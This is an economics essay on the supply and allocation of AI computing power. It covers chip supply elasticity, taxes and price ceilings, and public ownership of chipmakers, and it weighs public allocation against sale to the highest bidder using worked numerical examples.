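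Office holders left their plots fallow for almost two years longer than other members of the same household. The same office holder also rested plots from his own lineage for over two years longer than his other plots, a gap that differences in farming skill cannot explain. Goldstein and Udry estimate the lost output at just under one percent of Ghana's GDP. They call that calculation speculative, and it assumes similar losses across four regions when the survey covered part of one. They also think the system survives because it gives land to people who fall on hard times, and they point out that West Africa has almost no landless rural class.

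Most other studies find that insecure land rights have little or no effect on investment. Goldstein and Udry attribute the difference from their own result partly to how extreme the insecurity was in the villages they surveyed. A systematic review by Lawry, Samii and colleagues, *The impact of land property rights interventions on investment and agricultural productivity*, found that formal land rights brought significant productivity gains in Asia and Latin America and more limited ones in Africa. The gains may also depend on whether farmers can get credit and reach markets.

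A similar problem could arise with computing time. A research group that might lose its allocation every few months has little reason to spend a year adapting its software to the machine. That is a reason to give users a secure term, whether a company or a government owns the hardware.

### Why a chip is like land this year but not over ten years

Marshall then varied his example of the stones. If they lay scattered over public ground, people would search for them until the expected find was only just worth the effort. If they were brittle and easy to replace, their price would stay close to the cost of getting new ones, and their users would soon bear all of any tax. His intermediate case is stones that last for some time and take some time to replace. A tax on these falls mostly on the owners at first. Then people look for fewer new stones, the stock shrinks, and users pay more until the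 rental covers the full cost again.

Chips are an intermediate case, and Marshall called the income from such equipment quasi-rent. Once someone has built a machine, its earnings depend on demand, as the rent of land does, but people build machines because they expect those earnings.

With cooling and other overheads, an existing chip uses about two kilowatt-hours of electricity every hour, which costs about 20 cents at an illustrative price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. An H100 rented for about $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026. Staff and repairs add to the running cost, but the owner would probably keep the chip on even if its rental price halved. For this year, then, a chip owner is in nearly the same position as a landowner, and a tax or a price ceiling would mostly reduce the quasi-rent.

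Over ten years the supply of chips is not fixed, because they wear out and go out of date. Marshall compared the supply of machines to a boiler's safety valve, held shut by the cost of production. New machines come in when expected earnings exceed that cost, and the stock gradually shrinks when they fall short. Even a Georgist organisation accepts, in its entry on *Quasi-rent*, that taxing machines' earnings reduces long-run supply, whereas taxing the rent of land does not.

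Supply can grow quickly and still be fixed in the economist's sense, as long as a higher price would add little to it. Buyers and foundries had settled much of the growth in AI computing capacity during 2025 through earlier orders, so a higher price that year would have added little capacity.

Supply can respond a little to a higher price, even within a year. Ricardo's farmer could double his spending on the best land and harvest another 85 quarters of grain on top of the first 100. Marshall expected the owners of valuable machines to run them in double shifts. Chip owners can likewise fill idle hours and keep older models in service, and chip designers can outbid phone makers for wafers. The supply of usable land can also grow. Schwartz suggests that George's proposals lost their appeal partly because cars and highways brought distant land within reach of commuters.

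The slowest supply responses depend on future prices. Marshall reasoned that farmers in a wartime shortage would buy more fertiliser for the coming harvest but would hardly change their plans for improvements that would pay off only after the war. Foundries face the same choice. TSMC's fully reserved Arizona plant will not begin mass production until 2030, so the company's decision to build it depends less on what it can charge in 2026 than on what customers will commit to pay in 2030.

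## Do higher prices or private ownership increase the supply of chips?

A higher price for computing power adds few chips within months, noticeably more after two to four years, and perhaps a great many over a decade, provided investors expect the price to last. That expectation seems to matter more than who owns the factories.

### Within a few months

TSMC can make more chips in its existing factories by running the machines harder. Its 3-nanometre lines, which make the newest accelerators for Nvidia and Google, ran at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025. They have run near or above 100 percent since late that year, partly because TSMC has postponed maintenance, CNAS reports. The company can make this gain only once, and it will eventually have to do the postponed maintenance.

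TSMC can also switch machines from one product to another. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said the company was converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work and planned to close two old factories and use the space for leading-edge chips. Much of this moves capacity rather than adding it, because the 5-nanometre lines were also full and a converted machine stops making 5-nanometre chips.

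Even so, 3-nanometre sales grew quickly. They rose from 25 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 33 percent in the third, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's October earnings call. Total sales rose from $35.9 billion to $46.7 billion over the same period. If wafers made up a steady share of the total, 3-nanometre revenue rose by about 70 percent in two quarters. That increase overstates how much supply responded to the price in 2026, since part of it came from higher prices and TSMC had probably ordered most of the extra equipment earlier.

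Some prices for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, rose more than 600 percent in 2025, but CNAS found that long-term contracts often commit so much production that buyers cannot get more at any price.

CNAS describes this supply as inelastic in the short term but does not put a number on it. If memory makers had responded to a 600 percent price rise by getting 20 percent more from their existing lines, which is a generous assumption, the elasticity would be 20 ÷ 600, or about 0.03. A real estimate is much harder to get because output in 2025 depended on the prices that memory makers had expected two or three years before, when they decided what to build. Comparing one year's output with the same year's price will therefore show almost no response, even if prices strongly affect the industry over time.

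Owners of computing power can also keep old equipment running longer. Meta said it would extend the planned life of some older data centres because it could not get new servers fast enough. Customers who could not get Nvidia's newest chips rented older ones, which helped push up rental prices for the H100. A server kept in use for an extra year adds as much to that year's stock as a new one of the same speed. But older servers use more electricity per calculation, so the gain is smaller where power is short.

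### Factories and packaging lines

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that the company needs two to three years to build a factory and another one to two to bring it up to full output, SemiWiki reports. CNAS estimates that construction alone takes two to four years, and sometimes longer. In January 2026, Wei said that the $52–56 billion TSMC planned to spend in 2026 would add almost no capacity that year and only a little in 2027. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes him as looking to 2028 and 2029 instead.

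A company can save some time where it already has a site. In October TSMC announced another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, which it expects to start volume production in the first half of 2028, less than two years after the announcement. It also moved the start of its second Arizona factory, whose building was already finished, from the second half of 2027 to the third quarter, which saves a few months at most.

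TSMC cannot always expand faster by spending more, because it depends on toolmakers. In its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion. 张 reports that by October TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, was describing equipment supply as tight. The most advanced machines, which only ASML makes, were already scarce in the spring.

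Packaging supply responded faster and was no longer the main bottleneck by the spring of 2026. Packaging lines need no EUV machines and cost far less than a chip factory. TSMC set aside only 10 to 20 percent of its 2026 capital budget for packaging, testing, mask making and a few other items, compared with 70 to 80 percent for advanced processes. Some shortage remained, though. Analysts reportedly cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip output from four million to three million because Google could not get enough packaging.

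Memory makers will take longest to increase supply. They are spending more, but Deloitte does not expect the new supply until 2029 or 2030 (*Why memory chip crunch is greater than expected*, 2026). In the past they could raise output without many new factories by fitting more memory onto each wafer. CNAS reports that such improvements have stalled over the past decade, so making more memory now requires more factories.

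### Data centres

A finished accelerator also needs a building with power. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that a large operator waits 22 months between project approval and first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The full wait is longer in every country, because these estimates exclude the time needed to get the main permits and a plan for power, as well as the roughly one year between running the first chips and reaching full capacity.

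Build times for individual projects vary much more than the averages. OpenAI switched on the first 147 megawatts of its data centre in Abilene, Texas, after 13 months. Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a 100-megawatt site.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also modelled what such a delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt American data centre worth roughly $10 billion over its life.

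| Change | Loss in lifetime value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, with 60 percent passed on to buyers | $172 million |

The year's delay reduces the project's value by about 5.5 percent. The model assumes 70 percent utilisation and a price of $10 an hour for an Nvidia GB200, and its developers trust the ranking of the items more than any single figure. The ranking is plausible because chips and other computing equipment, which cost about the same everywhere, make up most of the project's cost.

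In the same model, a 5 percent rise in revenue increases the data centre's value by about 8.5 percent, more than a year's delay takes away. But expecting higher revenue does not move a developer up the queue for a grid connection. In the United States, new power sources waited five years on average for a connection in 2023, compared with less than two in 2000–2007. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive in North America, and sometimes five. Developers can pay to get round the queue by burning gas on site, which saves a year or more, but GE Vernova, one of the biggest turbine makers, is sold out through 2028.

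Governments control much of this wait. Officials in the UAE can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. In the United States, local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of data-centre projects in 2025, by one count cited in The Economist. A government can get some more computing power by speeding up permits and connections, without owning chips or setting their price. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend this over subsidies because the companies already have plenty of money.

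### Why chipmakers invested late

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and demand for AI chips rose sharply in 2023. Yet TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and in 2024 than in 2022. TSMC then increased its capital spending by 37 percent in 2025, to $41 billion, and twice raised its plan for 2026, which reached $60–64 billion in July. In October it kept that figure but said it would spend more in 2026–2028 than in the previous three years, according to Focus Taiwan. Analysts expect about $75 billion in 2027.

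TSMC's customers have increased their investment much faster than their suppliers have. The Economist found that five big cloud companies had tripled their capital spending since 2024, to more than $750 billion a year, while about 50 of their hardware suppliers, including makers of chipmaking tools, had raised theirs by only half. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* argues that the cloud companies would spend even more if more chips were available. TSMC's investment fell from about half of its sales in 2022 to a third in 2026, partly because sales grew so much.

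Chipmakers had reasons to hesitate before expanding. During the pandemic, carmakers and electronics firms cancelled orders, then could not get chips when demand came back, and ordered the same chips twice to be safe. Manufacturers expanded to meet those orders and ended up with idle lines and large losses. Memory makers have gone through many similar cycles, in which a shortage raises prices, every producer builds, and the new factories open together after demand has cooled. More than 20 significant companies made memory in the 1990s, and bankruptcies have helped reduce that number to three. The survivors were losing money on memory in 2023, when they would have had to start building for 2026.

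A foundry takes an unusually large risk when it builds. Nearly all of its costs go into factories and equipment, so it saves little by cutting production when orders fall. Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless spending would be a disaster for TSMC. Stratechery accepts that this caution is rational but points out that building too little passes the risk to TSMC's customers, who lose the revenue they could have earned with more chips. On this view, pleading from customers will not change TSMC's mind, and it will build faster only if it fears losing business to Samsung or Intel.

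Customers can also change TSMC's mind by taking on some of the risk themselves, as Nvidia does with its advance commitments to suppliers. TSMC has checked demand directly by sending teams to look at building progress and power supply at American data centres, and Wei said in October that the results were good. But a commitment is reliable only if the customer can pay for it. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), the market analyst Zavier Wong warned that chipmakers would quickly be affected if the biggest buyers slowed their spending. Some rents for new chips fell within weeks of that warning, so Wei's nervousness seems reasonable.

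An announced investment also does not guarantee that a factory will be built by a given date. TSMC said in July that it would invest another $100 billion in Arizona, for a total of $265 billion. When an analyst asked about the schedule, Wei said it would depend on the market.

### New producers over a decade

TSMC now needs five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach full production, so a newcomer starting in 2026 could hardly compete at the leading edge before the early 2030s unless it licensed someone else's technology. Elon Musk has announced a "Terafab" that, with Intel's help, is meant to outproduce the entire chip industry. The Economist thought it unlikely to make anything before 2028, and then only a fraction of what Musk has promised. By October TSMC was discussing whether it could use the Terafab's capacity, on condition that TSMC ran the plant, so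 the Terafab may end up adding to TSMC's output instead of competing with it.

Samsung and Intel already have factories and expertise, but they lack enough large customers for their most advanced processes. Moving a chip design to a different foundry takes years, and if the new process falls short, the customer can miss a whole product generation. Stratechery notes that manufacturing is a small part of a complete AI system's cost, so a chip designer would take this risk to save little. A higher TSMC price therefore pushes few customers towards rivals, and without customers the rivals cannot justify the investment.

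The memory industry shows that chip supply can grow without new producers. After three decades of price spikes, fewer producers remain, but they make far more memory than the whole industry did in the 1990s.

Some apparent shortages of chip materials come from a lack of refining plants, which anyone with money could build. Akimitsu finds that refining is the most concentrated stage of mineral supply and that deposits are the least concentrated. China supplies almost all gallium, a trace by-product of common aluminium ores. Other countries could refine it if someone paid for the plants and accepted the risk that China might later undercut their prices.

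### The 100 units in the long run

The example of 100 units of computing capacity has a different result over ten years than over one. Demand is still P = 300 − 2Q, and each unit still costs 20 a year to run. If building a unit costs another 40 for each year of its life, its owner must earn 60 a year from it to cover all costs.

With 100 units in use, the price is 100. Owners earn 40 per unit above their full cost, so investors build more. They stop at 120 units, when the price has fallen to 300 − 240 = 60. Each unit then earns 40 above its running cost, just enough to repay the cost of building it.

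Owners will build at a price of 60 without the tax, but a permanent tax of 50 a unit raises that to 110. Nobody builds at a price of 100, so units wear out without being replaced until 95 remain and the price reaches 110. Owners bear the whole tax in the first year, but buyers bear it in the long run because they pay 110 instead of 60. The government collects 4,750 a year and buyers lose 5,375, a net loss of 625 a year.

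A price ceiling of 50 does more damage. Owners keep existing units running because they net 30 on each, but no investor will pay 40 a year for a new unit that earns 30, so replacement stops. If a fifth of the original 100 units retire each year, 60 are left after two years and none after five, while buyers want 125.

| | What an owner must earn per unit | Long-run capacity | Long-run price |
|---|---|---|---|
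| No intervention | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| Permanent tax of 50 | 110 | 95 | 110 |
| Price ceiling of 50 | 60 | 0 | 50, with nothing for sale |
| Public subsidy for 35 percent of building costs | 46 | 127 | 46 |

The ceiling of 60 in the earlier example exactly covers the full cost, but it can still deter investment when demand is uncertain. Suppose an investor expects either a boom, with a price of 100, or a glut, in which the price falls to the running cost of 20. A new unit earns 80 above running cost in the boom and nothing in the glut. Without the ceiling, the investor needs at least a 50% chance of a boom to recover the remaining cost of 40. With it, the unit earns only 40 above running cost in the boom, so the investor will build only if a boom is certain.

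Memory makers face a similar gamble. They lost money in 2023, and in October 2026 Samsung forecast a third-quarter operating profit more than 780 percent higher than a year earlier. Part of that profit makes up for the slump and compensates for the risk of another, so a government that looked only at 2026 would overestimate the windfall.

### Why a promise is hard to keep

A tax or a price cap has almost no effect on output until existing factories and chips need replacing. A government would therefore do best to promise low taxes before companies build and then tax heavily afterwards, and investors know this. Economists call this a commitment problem. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described it in 1977, using patents as one example. After someone has invented a product, society gains if everyone may copy it, but a government that allows this will see fewer inventions.

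Fear of a future tax can reduce supply. Suppose investors in the example think there is a 40 percent chance in any year that the government will impose the tax of 50. They expect to pay 20 a year on average, so they build only until the price falls to 80, which happens at 110 units. The economy loses ten units even if the government never collects the tax.

Uncertainty about future government policy affects investment in chip factories more than purchases of chips. A cloud company that buys accelerators has to guess what the government will do over the next four or five years. TSMC is planning factories that will open around 2030 and earn money long after that, so it has to guess the policies of governments that haven't been elected yet.

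Governments can reduce investors' fear of losing their profits. They can exempt capacity built after a certain date, although investors may reasonably worry that a later government will move the date. They can sign contracts that courts will enforce, or buy output in advance at a fixed price, so that taxpayers bear the loss if demand collapses. Investors are also more likely to trust a government that has left such profits alone in the past. A government could still tax earnings beyond what investors needed to justify building, but to design the tax, officials would have to know how much that was, including enough to cover the bad years.

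### Public money and public ownership

Private owners in the example build 120 units only if they compete. A single private owner with the same costs would profit most by keeping 60 units, charging 180 for each, and letting the other 40 existing units wear out. A public owner could choose to build 120 units and charge 60. It could also charge 50 if taxpayers covered the loss of 10 a unit, or 1,250 a year on the 125 units buyers would want.

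TSMC looks only partly like the single owner. It has little competition at the leading edge, and its gross margin reached 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026 while it invested a smaller share of sales than in 2022. But it has nearly 20 factories under construction, and Wei said in October that he did not want to leave business for others. Fear of a glut explains its slow start about as well as market power does.

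Taiwan's government helped create TSMC. In 1987 it provided nearly half of the starting capital, and the Dutch company Philips provided more than a quarter, along with technology. Much of the rest came from wealthy Taiwanese families whom officials had pressed to invest after large American chip companies turned the project down. Public money paid for a risk that private investors would not take. But TSMC's managers ran the company commercially from the start, and most of its growth came after private shareholders owned the majority. The government later sold most of its shares and now holds about 6 percent. The case is good evidence for public start-up capital but weak evidence about permanent public ownership. It is also a single success, and state-backed chip firms that failed get less attention.

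The United States chose subsidies. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for factories and added a 25 percent tax credit for chipmaking investment, which Congress later raised to 35 percent. In the example, a 35 percent subsidy on building costs raises capacity from 120 to 127. TSMC's Arizona project received up to $6.6 billion in grants, about 2.5 percent of the $265 billion it now plans to spend there. The tax credit is worth far more than the grants, and tariff threats also pushed companies to build in America. It is hard to say how much each contributed, and harder to say how many extra chips the world gets. If TSMC builds factories in Arizona that it would otherwise have built in Taiwan, the subsidy changes where chips are made, not how many. TSMC expects its foreign factories to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 later, so buyers or shareholders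 pay something for the move.

Intel offers a cleaner test of ownership itself. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent for $8.9 billion, but Intel was already due to receive nearly all of that money under public programmes. The stake did not solve Intel's main problem, the lack of big outside customers for its factories. Intel's market value more than doubled in the six months to the spring of 2026, but The Economist attributed the rise to demand for its processors, which AI agents use heavily. The deal may yet make other companies more reluctant to accept grants. The government turned Intel's grant into a purchase of shares less than a year after finalising it, and although Intel agreed, the next recipient has to wonder what Washington will ask for afterwards.

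Japan is trying to start a leading-edge chipmaker almost from nothing. Eight Japanese companies founded Rapidus in 2022 with a combined 7.3 billion yen, a tiny sum in this industry, and the government has since committed well over a trillion yen. Rapidus licensed technology from IBM, began running a pilot line in Hokkaido in 2025 and set 2027 as its target for mass production. The government has clearly funded a project that private investors would not have. The project will add to the supply of chips only if Rapidus can make them reliably and find customers. Finding customers has been the harder part for Samsung and Intel, which have far more experience.

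China has gone furthest in state support for chip production. It has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* describes a state-backed plan to raise production of relatively advanced chips from under 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within one to two years, with a further 500,000 by 2030. Central and local governments asked Hua Hong, which used to make only older types of chip, to join the foundry SMIC in the effort, and also influence which chip designers get the output. Few private companies would expand this fast with costs so much higher than TSMC's.

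Export controls stop SMIC from buying EUV machines, so it makes its best chips with older tools. People familiar with its work told Nikkei Asia that the quality and quantity of its output were still the main bottleneck. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite estimates that China's output of AI chips, measured by computing power, was 1 to 4 percent of the United States' in 2025 and will be only 1 to 2 percent in 2026. A private SMIC would face the same ban, so these figures are not evidence against state ownership, but they do show that a government can gain little by spending more when it cannot get the machines.

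## When does public allocation do better than sale to the highest bidder?

Higher prices add few chips within a year or two, so the main question in the short run is who gets the existing ones. Economists usually start from the view that they should go to the highest bidder. A public agency can do better only if its choices are good enough to make up for its mistakes and delays.

### What a seller learns from a bid

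The best-known argument for selling comes from radio. In the 1950s the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave frequencies away free, after hearings at which applicants tried to show that they would serve the public best. Supporters said the government had to choose who got frequencies because they were scarce. The economist Ronald Coase (1959), in *The Federal Communications Commission*, replied that land, labour and capital are scarce too, and that scarcity alone does not call for regulation. He thought prices were especially useful because users as varied as police forces, taxi firms, oil prospectors and film companies all wanted frequencies.

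Computing power has at least as many uses. An official choosing between a drug company, a bank and a chatbot developer would need to know what each could do with another thousand chip-hours, and whether it could get the same result with fewer. The applicants know far more about this than the official, and they can exaggerate in an application with little risk. A bidder who exaggerates risks paying more than the computing power is worth to them.

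Coase also argued that holders should be able to sell or share their rights. Someone who receives a chip-hour for free gives up its resale price by using it, so even a badly chosen owner has a reason to sell it. In November 2026, for example, some AI companies looked for others to take over capacity they had leased.

Resale corrects mistakes in the first allocation only if trading costs are low. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) argue in *Photons = Tokens* that these costs are substantial in AI computing, so the first allocation affects efficiency as well as fairness. Multi-year contracts, large deposits and the work of moving software to another provider support their view.

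Markets do not always allocate well. Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2009), in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, stress that Coase wanted economists to compare markets and governments as they actually work, including the costs of both. A flaw in the market is therefore not enough to justify public allocation, since the public agency may have worse flaws.

### Buyers with unequal amounts of money

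A bid depends on how much the buyer wants something and on how much money the buyer has. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity*, worked out when the second influence is large enough for equal rations to beat a market price. He took the ideal allocation to be whatever people would buy if they all had the same income. Equal rations miss this ideal because they ignore differences in need, and a market price misses it because richer people buy more. With a fixed supply, his result is:

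advantage of the price system = variance in need − variance in purchases due to unequal incomes

Suppose four research groups share 80 chip-hours. Two are rich and two are poor, and one of each pair has a somewhat greater need.

| Research group | Ideal | Equal shares | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, greater need | 22 | 20 | 27 |
| Rich, smaller need | 18 | 20 | 23 |
| Poor, greater need | 22 | 20 | 17 |
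| Poor, smaller need | 18 | 20 | 13 |

The market leaves every group 5 hours away from its ideal share, while equal shares are off by only 2. If needs differed more, so that the ideal shares were 28 and 12 hours, the market would still be off by 5 but equal shares would be off by 8, so the market would do better. Weitzman also found that a higher market-clearing price strengthens the case for rations, because income differences then matter more.

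Weitzman's model does not support equal rations across the AI industry, where a university group may need eight H100s and OpenAI uses the equivalent of more than a million. Equal shares make more sense among doctoral students in one department. The model also leaves out who receives the money from sales, which Weitzman warned might be the most important consideration.

Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023), in *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, include that money. In their model, a government wants to help people in need but cannot see directly who they are. It can see a label, such as "student" or "low income", and it can learn from prices how much each person is willing to pay. They find two situations in which the government should offer some of the goods free or below the market price:

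- The label identifies a group that the government would rather help than collect revenue from, everyone in the group wants the good, and the government has no way to send the group cash.
- Within a group, low willingness to pay is strong evidence of need.

Otherwise the government does better to sell the goods and spend the revenue on the people it wants to help. If it can send cash to a group, it should never give the whole group the good for free. In one example where cash payments are possible, the government should hand out at most about 20 percent of the goods at random. Akbarpour and colleagues think market allocation is best in many and perhaps most settings, especially when the buyers are corporations, because a government can nearly always find a better use for the revenue than a gift to shareholders.

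Unequal wealth is a weak reason to give AI companies cheap chips, since even small companies may belong to wealthy investors. It is a better reason to help students or poorly funded universities. Where officials can check who is eligible, Akbarpour and colleagues find that the goods given away should usually be of middling quality, because selling the best ones raises the most revenue. For computing power, that would mean giving students time on chips a generation or two old and selling time on the newest.

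A private market can strengthen the case for offering a free or subsidised public option alongside it. *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution* (2024) shows this for cases in which the people with the greatest need are willing to pay the least. A plausible reason is that buyers with money go to the private market and leave the public option to the rest. Similarly, researchers who can afford better terms from a cloud company would not queue for older public machines.

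### Allocating without money

An agency can also learn what people want without charging them money. One method is to give everyone the same budget of points and set the number of points each good requires so that demand equals supply. Each research group might receive 100 points, and an hour on new chips during the day might require five times as many points as an hour on old chips at night. A group with flexible work would choose old chips at night and get more hours. *Targeting Without Transfers* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, a lottery in which people choose which goods to enter for produces the same allocation as equal point budgets.

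How a group spends its points shows which hours it prefers, but cannot show that its project matters more than another group's. Every group will spend all its points because the points have no other use, whereas a company that bids money gives up something else it could have bought.

A simple lottery needs even less information and leaves officials little room for favouritism. It works best when most applicants would make good use of the prize. But a free prize attracts people with little use for it, so a lottery usually needs an entry requirement.

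### Benefits and harms to other people

Even if every buyer had the same amount of money, bids would leave out effects on other people (externalities). Litowitz and colleagues compare a question about how bacteria resist antibiotics with one about how to get more clicks on an advertisement. Answering the first could help millions of people and earn the researcher nothing, but the advertiser will pay more for an answer to the second. They add that markets favour work with predictable value over research that might turn out to be very valuable.

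Suppose AI firms will pay 10 for a unit of computing time and use it to produce a total benefit to society of 10. A public-health laboratory can pay only 4 but would produce a benefit of 15, mostly for people who will never pay for it. The highest bidder is a firm, so an agency that gives the unit to the laboratory instead increases the total benefit by 5.

The agency will sometimes choose badly. If each mistake sends the unit to a use worth only 2, and the agency makes a mistake with probability *e*, public allocation beats the market when:

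15 × (1 − *e*) + 2 × *e* > 10

This holds if *e* is less than 5/13, about 38 percent. The threshold depends on how much the good use is worth and how bad the mistakes are.

| Value of the laboratory's work | Value after a mistake | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 20% |
| 15 | 2 | 38% |
| 30 | 2 | 71% |
| 15 | 8 | 71% |

An agency should therefore allocate computing time only where it expects a large gap between social and private value, or where even its weaker choices would do some good. It would have trouble checking its error rate, because nobody can observe social value directly and the benefits of research can take years to appear.

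The same arithmetic applies to a lottery, which does better than the market if more than about 62 percent of qualified applicants have projects as good as the laboratory's and the rest have projects worth 2.

The bid of 10 may overstate the unit's value to society. A firm that uses the unit mainly to take customers from a competitor may earn 10 while adding much less to total value, which makes it easier for the agency to do better than a sale. Some uses, such as fraud, do direct harm, and a criminal may be the highest bidder. The government can ban such uses without allocating computing time, but a ban works only if someone can detect violations, and checking buyers in advance may be easier.

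### A grant in place of an allocating agency

A grant of a little over 6 per unit would let the laboratory bid just over 10 and win the unit at auction. No agency would have to decide who gets computing time. If a firm had an unusually good use for the unit and was willing to pay 16, it could still outbid the laboratory. A cash grant also gives the laboratory a reason to economise, since it could spend what it saves on staff or equipment.

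The funder still has to choose the laboratory, though. A grant would also let a project worth 2 outbid the firms, so the funder's mistakes can do as much harm as the agency's. The main advantage of grants is that the funder has to judge only the projects it pays for and can leave everyone else to the market. Research funders already judge scientific proposals, while few officials have experience comparing a proposal with a commercial chatbot.

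As grant funding grows, each unit costs more, because the many laboratories bidding with public money have to outbid firms that value a unit at 11 or 12. When supply is fixed, the price increase goes to the owners of the chips.

A grant also works only if the seller accepts the highest bid, and in 2026 many sellers did not. A laboratory with a one-year grant could afford the hourly rate and still fail to get a contract, because cloud providers wanted commitments of several years. A government can deal with this by signing a long lease itself and dividing up the time, but then an agency must again allocate at least that capacity.

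### Sellers that compete with their customers

Some owners of an input prefer not to sell it to the highest bidder because they compete with the would-be buyers. Rey and Tirole (2006), in *A Primer on Foreclosure*, call an input essential if users cannot cheaply duplicate it when its owner shuts them out. The owner can shut rivals out by refusing to sell, setting an extremely high price, making the input incompatible with their products or signing an exclusive deal with one customer.

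Suppose a chip would produce a value of 10 in a cloud company's own AI service and 12 in a competitor's. If selling the chip to the competitor would force the cloud company to cut its prices and lose 5 in profit, the company will not sell it for less than 15. The competitor can pay at most 12, so the company keeps the chip, and customers get neither the better service nor the lower prices.

Economists of the Chicago school doubted that an owner would often withhold an input from competitors. If a competitor can make better use of the input, the owner should be able to sell it at a high price and share in the gain. Rey and Tirole explain why that may not work. After selling to one customer at a monopoly price, a supplier is tempted to sell to another, which reduces what the first can earn. Customers expect this and refuse to pay the monopoly price. The supplier can restore its profit by dealing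 with only one customer, or by buying one.

However, shutting out competitors, or foreclosure, does not in itself lower or raise welfare, according to CPB, the Dutch government's economic research bureau. An exclusive deal may, for example, lead a supplier to build capacity that it would not otherwise risk building. In AI computing, foreclosure is also hard to tell apart from shortage. Meta's decision not to supply chips to Anthropic in 2026 could have been an attempt to hold back a competitor, but Meta may have wanted the chips for itself.

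A regulator that finds harmful foreclosure can set the price at which the owner must sell, or reserve some capacity for competitors, without allocating every chip. Setting a price is hard because, as Rey and Tirole point out, competition authorities lack the staff and expertise to work out an owner's costs. In the Channel Tunnel case, the European Commission asked the railways that held the capacity to leave a quarter of it to newcomers. A rule like this is easier to check than a price, but officials still have to decide which newcomers qualify.

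### Lobbying, delay and resale

Firms will spend money to win free computing time that they could sell for 10 a unit. If ten firms each have a one-in-ten chance of winning a unit, each will spend up to 1 on lawyers, consultants and lobbying. Together they could spend 10, twice what society gains when the unit goes to the laboratory. Economists call this rent-seeking. A lottery doesn't necessarily stop it. The Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023) recounts that when the FCC replaced hearings with lotteries in 1981, applicants still had to file huge amounts of paperwork to prove they would serve the public interest.

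An agency can reduce rent-seeking by charging the market price to anyone who can afford it, because a firm gains little by lobbying for something it could buy for the same amount. It can also limit free computing time to a narrow group and keep the application short. Applicants would still be tempted to lobby over who qualifies.

Established firms may also capture the agency, so that it serves them instead of the public. According to the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, radio companies routinely opposed newcomers' applications, and regulators rarely approved them. Akimitsu cites the economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, who consider capture by established firms the main threat to open markets. An AI agency could favour established firms even without lobbying if it scored applicants on their track record, since Nvidia's and TSMC's existing customers would score best. Reserving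 some computing time for first-time applicants, or drawing lots among everyone who meets a minimum standard, would help.

Delay matters more for chips than for land. If an allocated unit stood idle for a third of its useful life, the laboratory's 15 would fall to 10, leaving the agency no room for error. A leading chip design is typically used to train the largest models for 3.9 years, and a nine-month decision would take up about a fifth of that time. If the chips stood idle meanwhile, the highest tolerable error rate would fall from 38 percent to about 20 percent. The agency can avoid most of this loss by renting the chips out until it decides. Private buyers also leave capacity idle, as companies did when they leased more than they needed during the shortage.

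Resale would solve the idle-time problem but might defeat the purpose of the allocation. A recipient with a use worth only 2 would sell to a firm with a use worth 10, so the agency's mistakes would do little harm. The laboratory's choice would depend on why it could pay only 4. If its researchers want to do the work but lack money, they will keep the unit. If the work is worth only 4 to them, they will sell the unit for 10 and the public will lose the research. Resale would also attract applicants who only want the money.

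Weitzman noted the same tension with ration tickets. Letting people sell them makes buyers and sellers better off by their own judgement, but the good may not reach those who need it most. One compromise is to ban sales but let recipients return unused computing time to the agency in exchange for time later. The agency can then reassign hours that would have sat idle, and the ban prevents speculators from reselling time.

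### Private and public power over computing

Some people favour public allocation because they think a few companies should not control something that many others need. Litowitz and colleagues point out that a handful of AI companies, which answer to shareholders, already use prices, usage limits and terms of service to decide who can use the leading models and how much. Akimitsu draws on an argument by Zingales that market power gives a company the money and the motive to seek political influence, which it can then use to protect its market power. The danger is greater with computing power than with most inputs, because a company that could withhold it would have leverage over medicine, banking, the press and scientific research at once.

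The objection is that public allocation would transfer this leverage to an institution that already has police, courts and taxes. A government could reward friendly companies with computing time and leave critics waiting, and applicants might censor themselves even if no official threatened them. Radio regulation gives this worry some support. According to the Fraser Institute, the FCC's early licences went beyond preventing interference and prescribed the service, the technology and even the business model. An agency that asked applicants to describe their projects would also learn a lot about companies' and universities' plans.

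Control over an input can also give a government power abroad. Akimitsu cites the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that a state with authority over a central point in a global network can cut off its adversaries and gather information from what passes through it. A country that depends on foreign chips may therefore distrust allocation by a foreign government at least as much as prices set by a foreign company.

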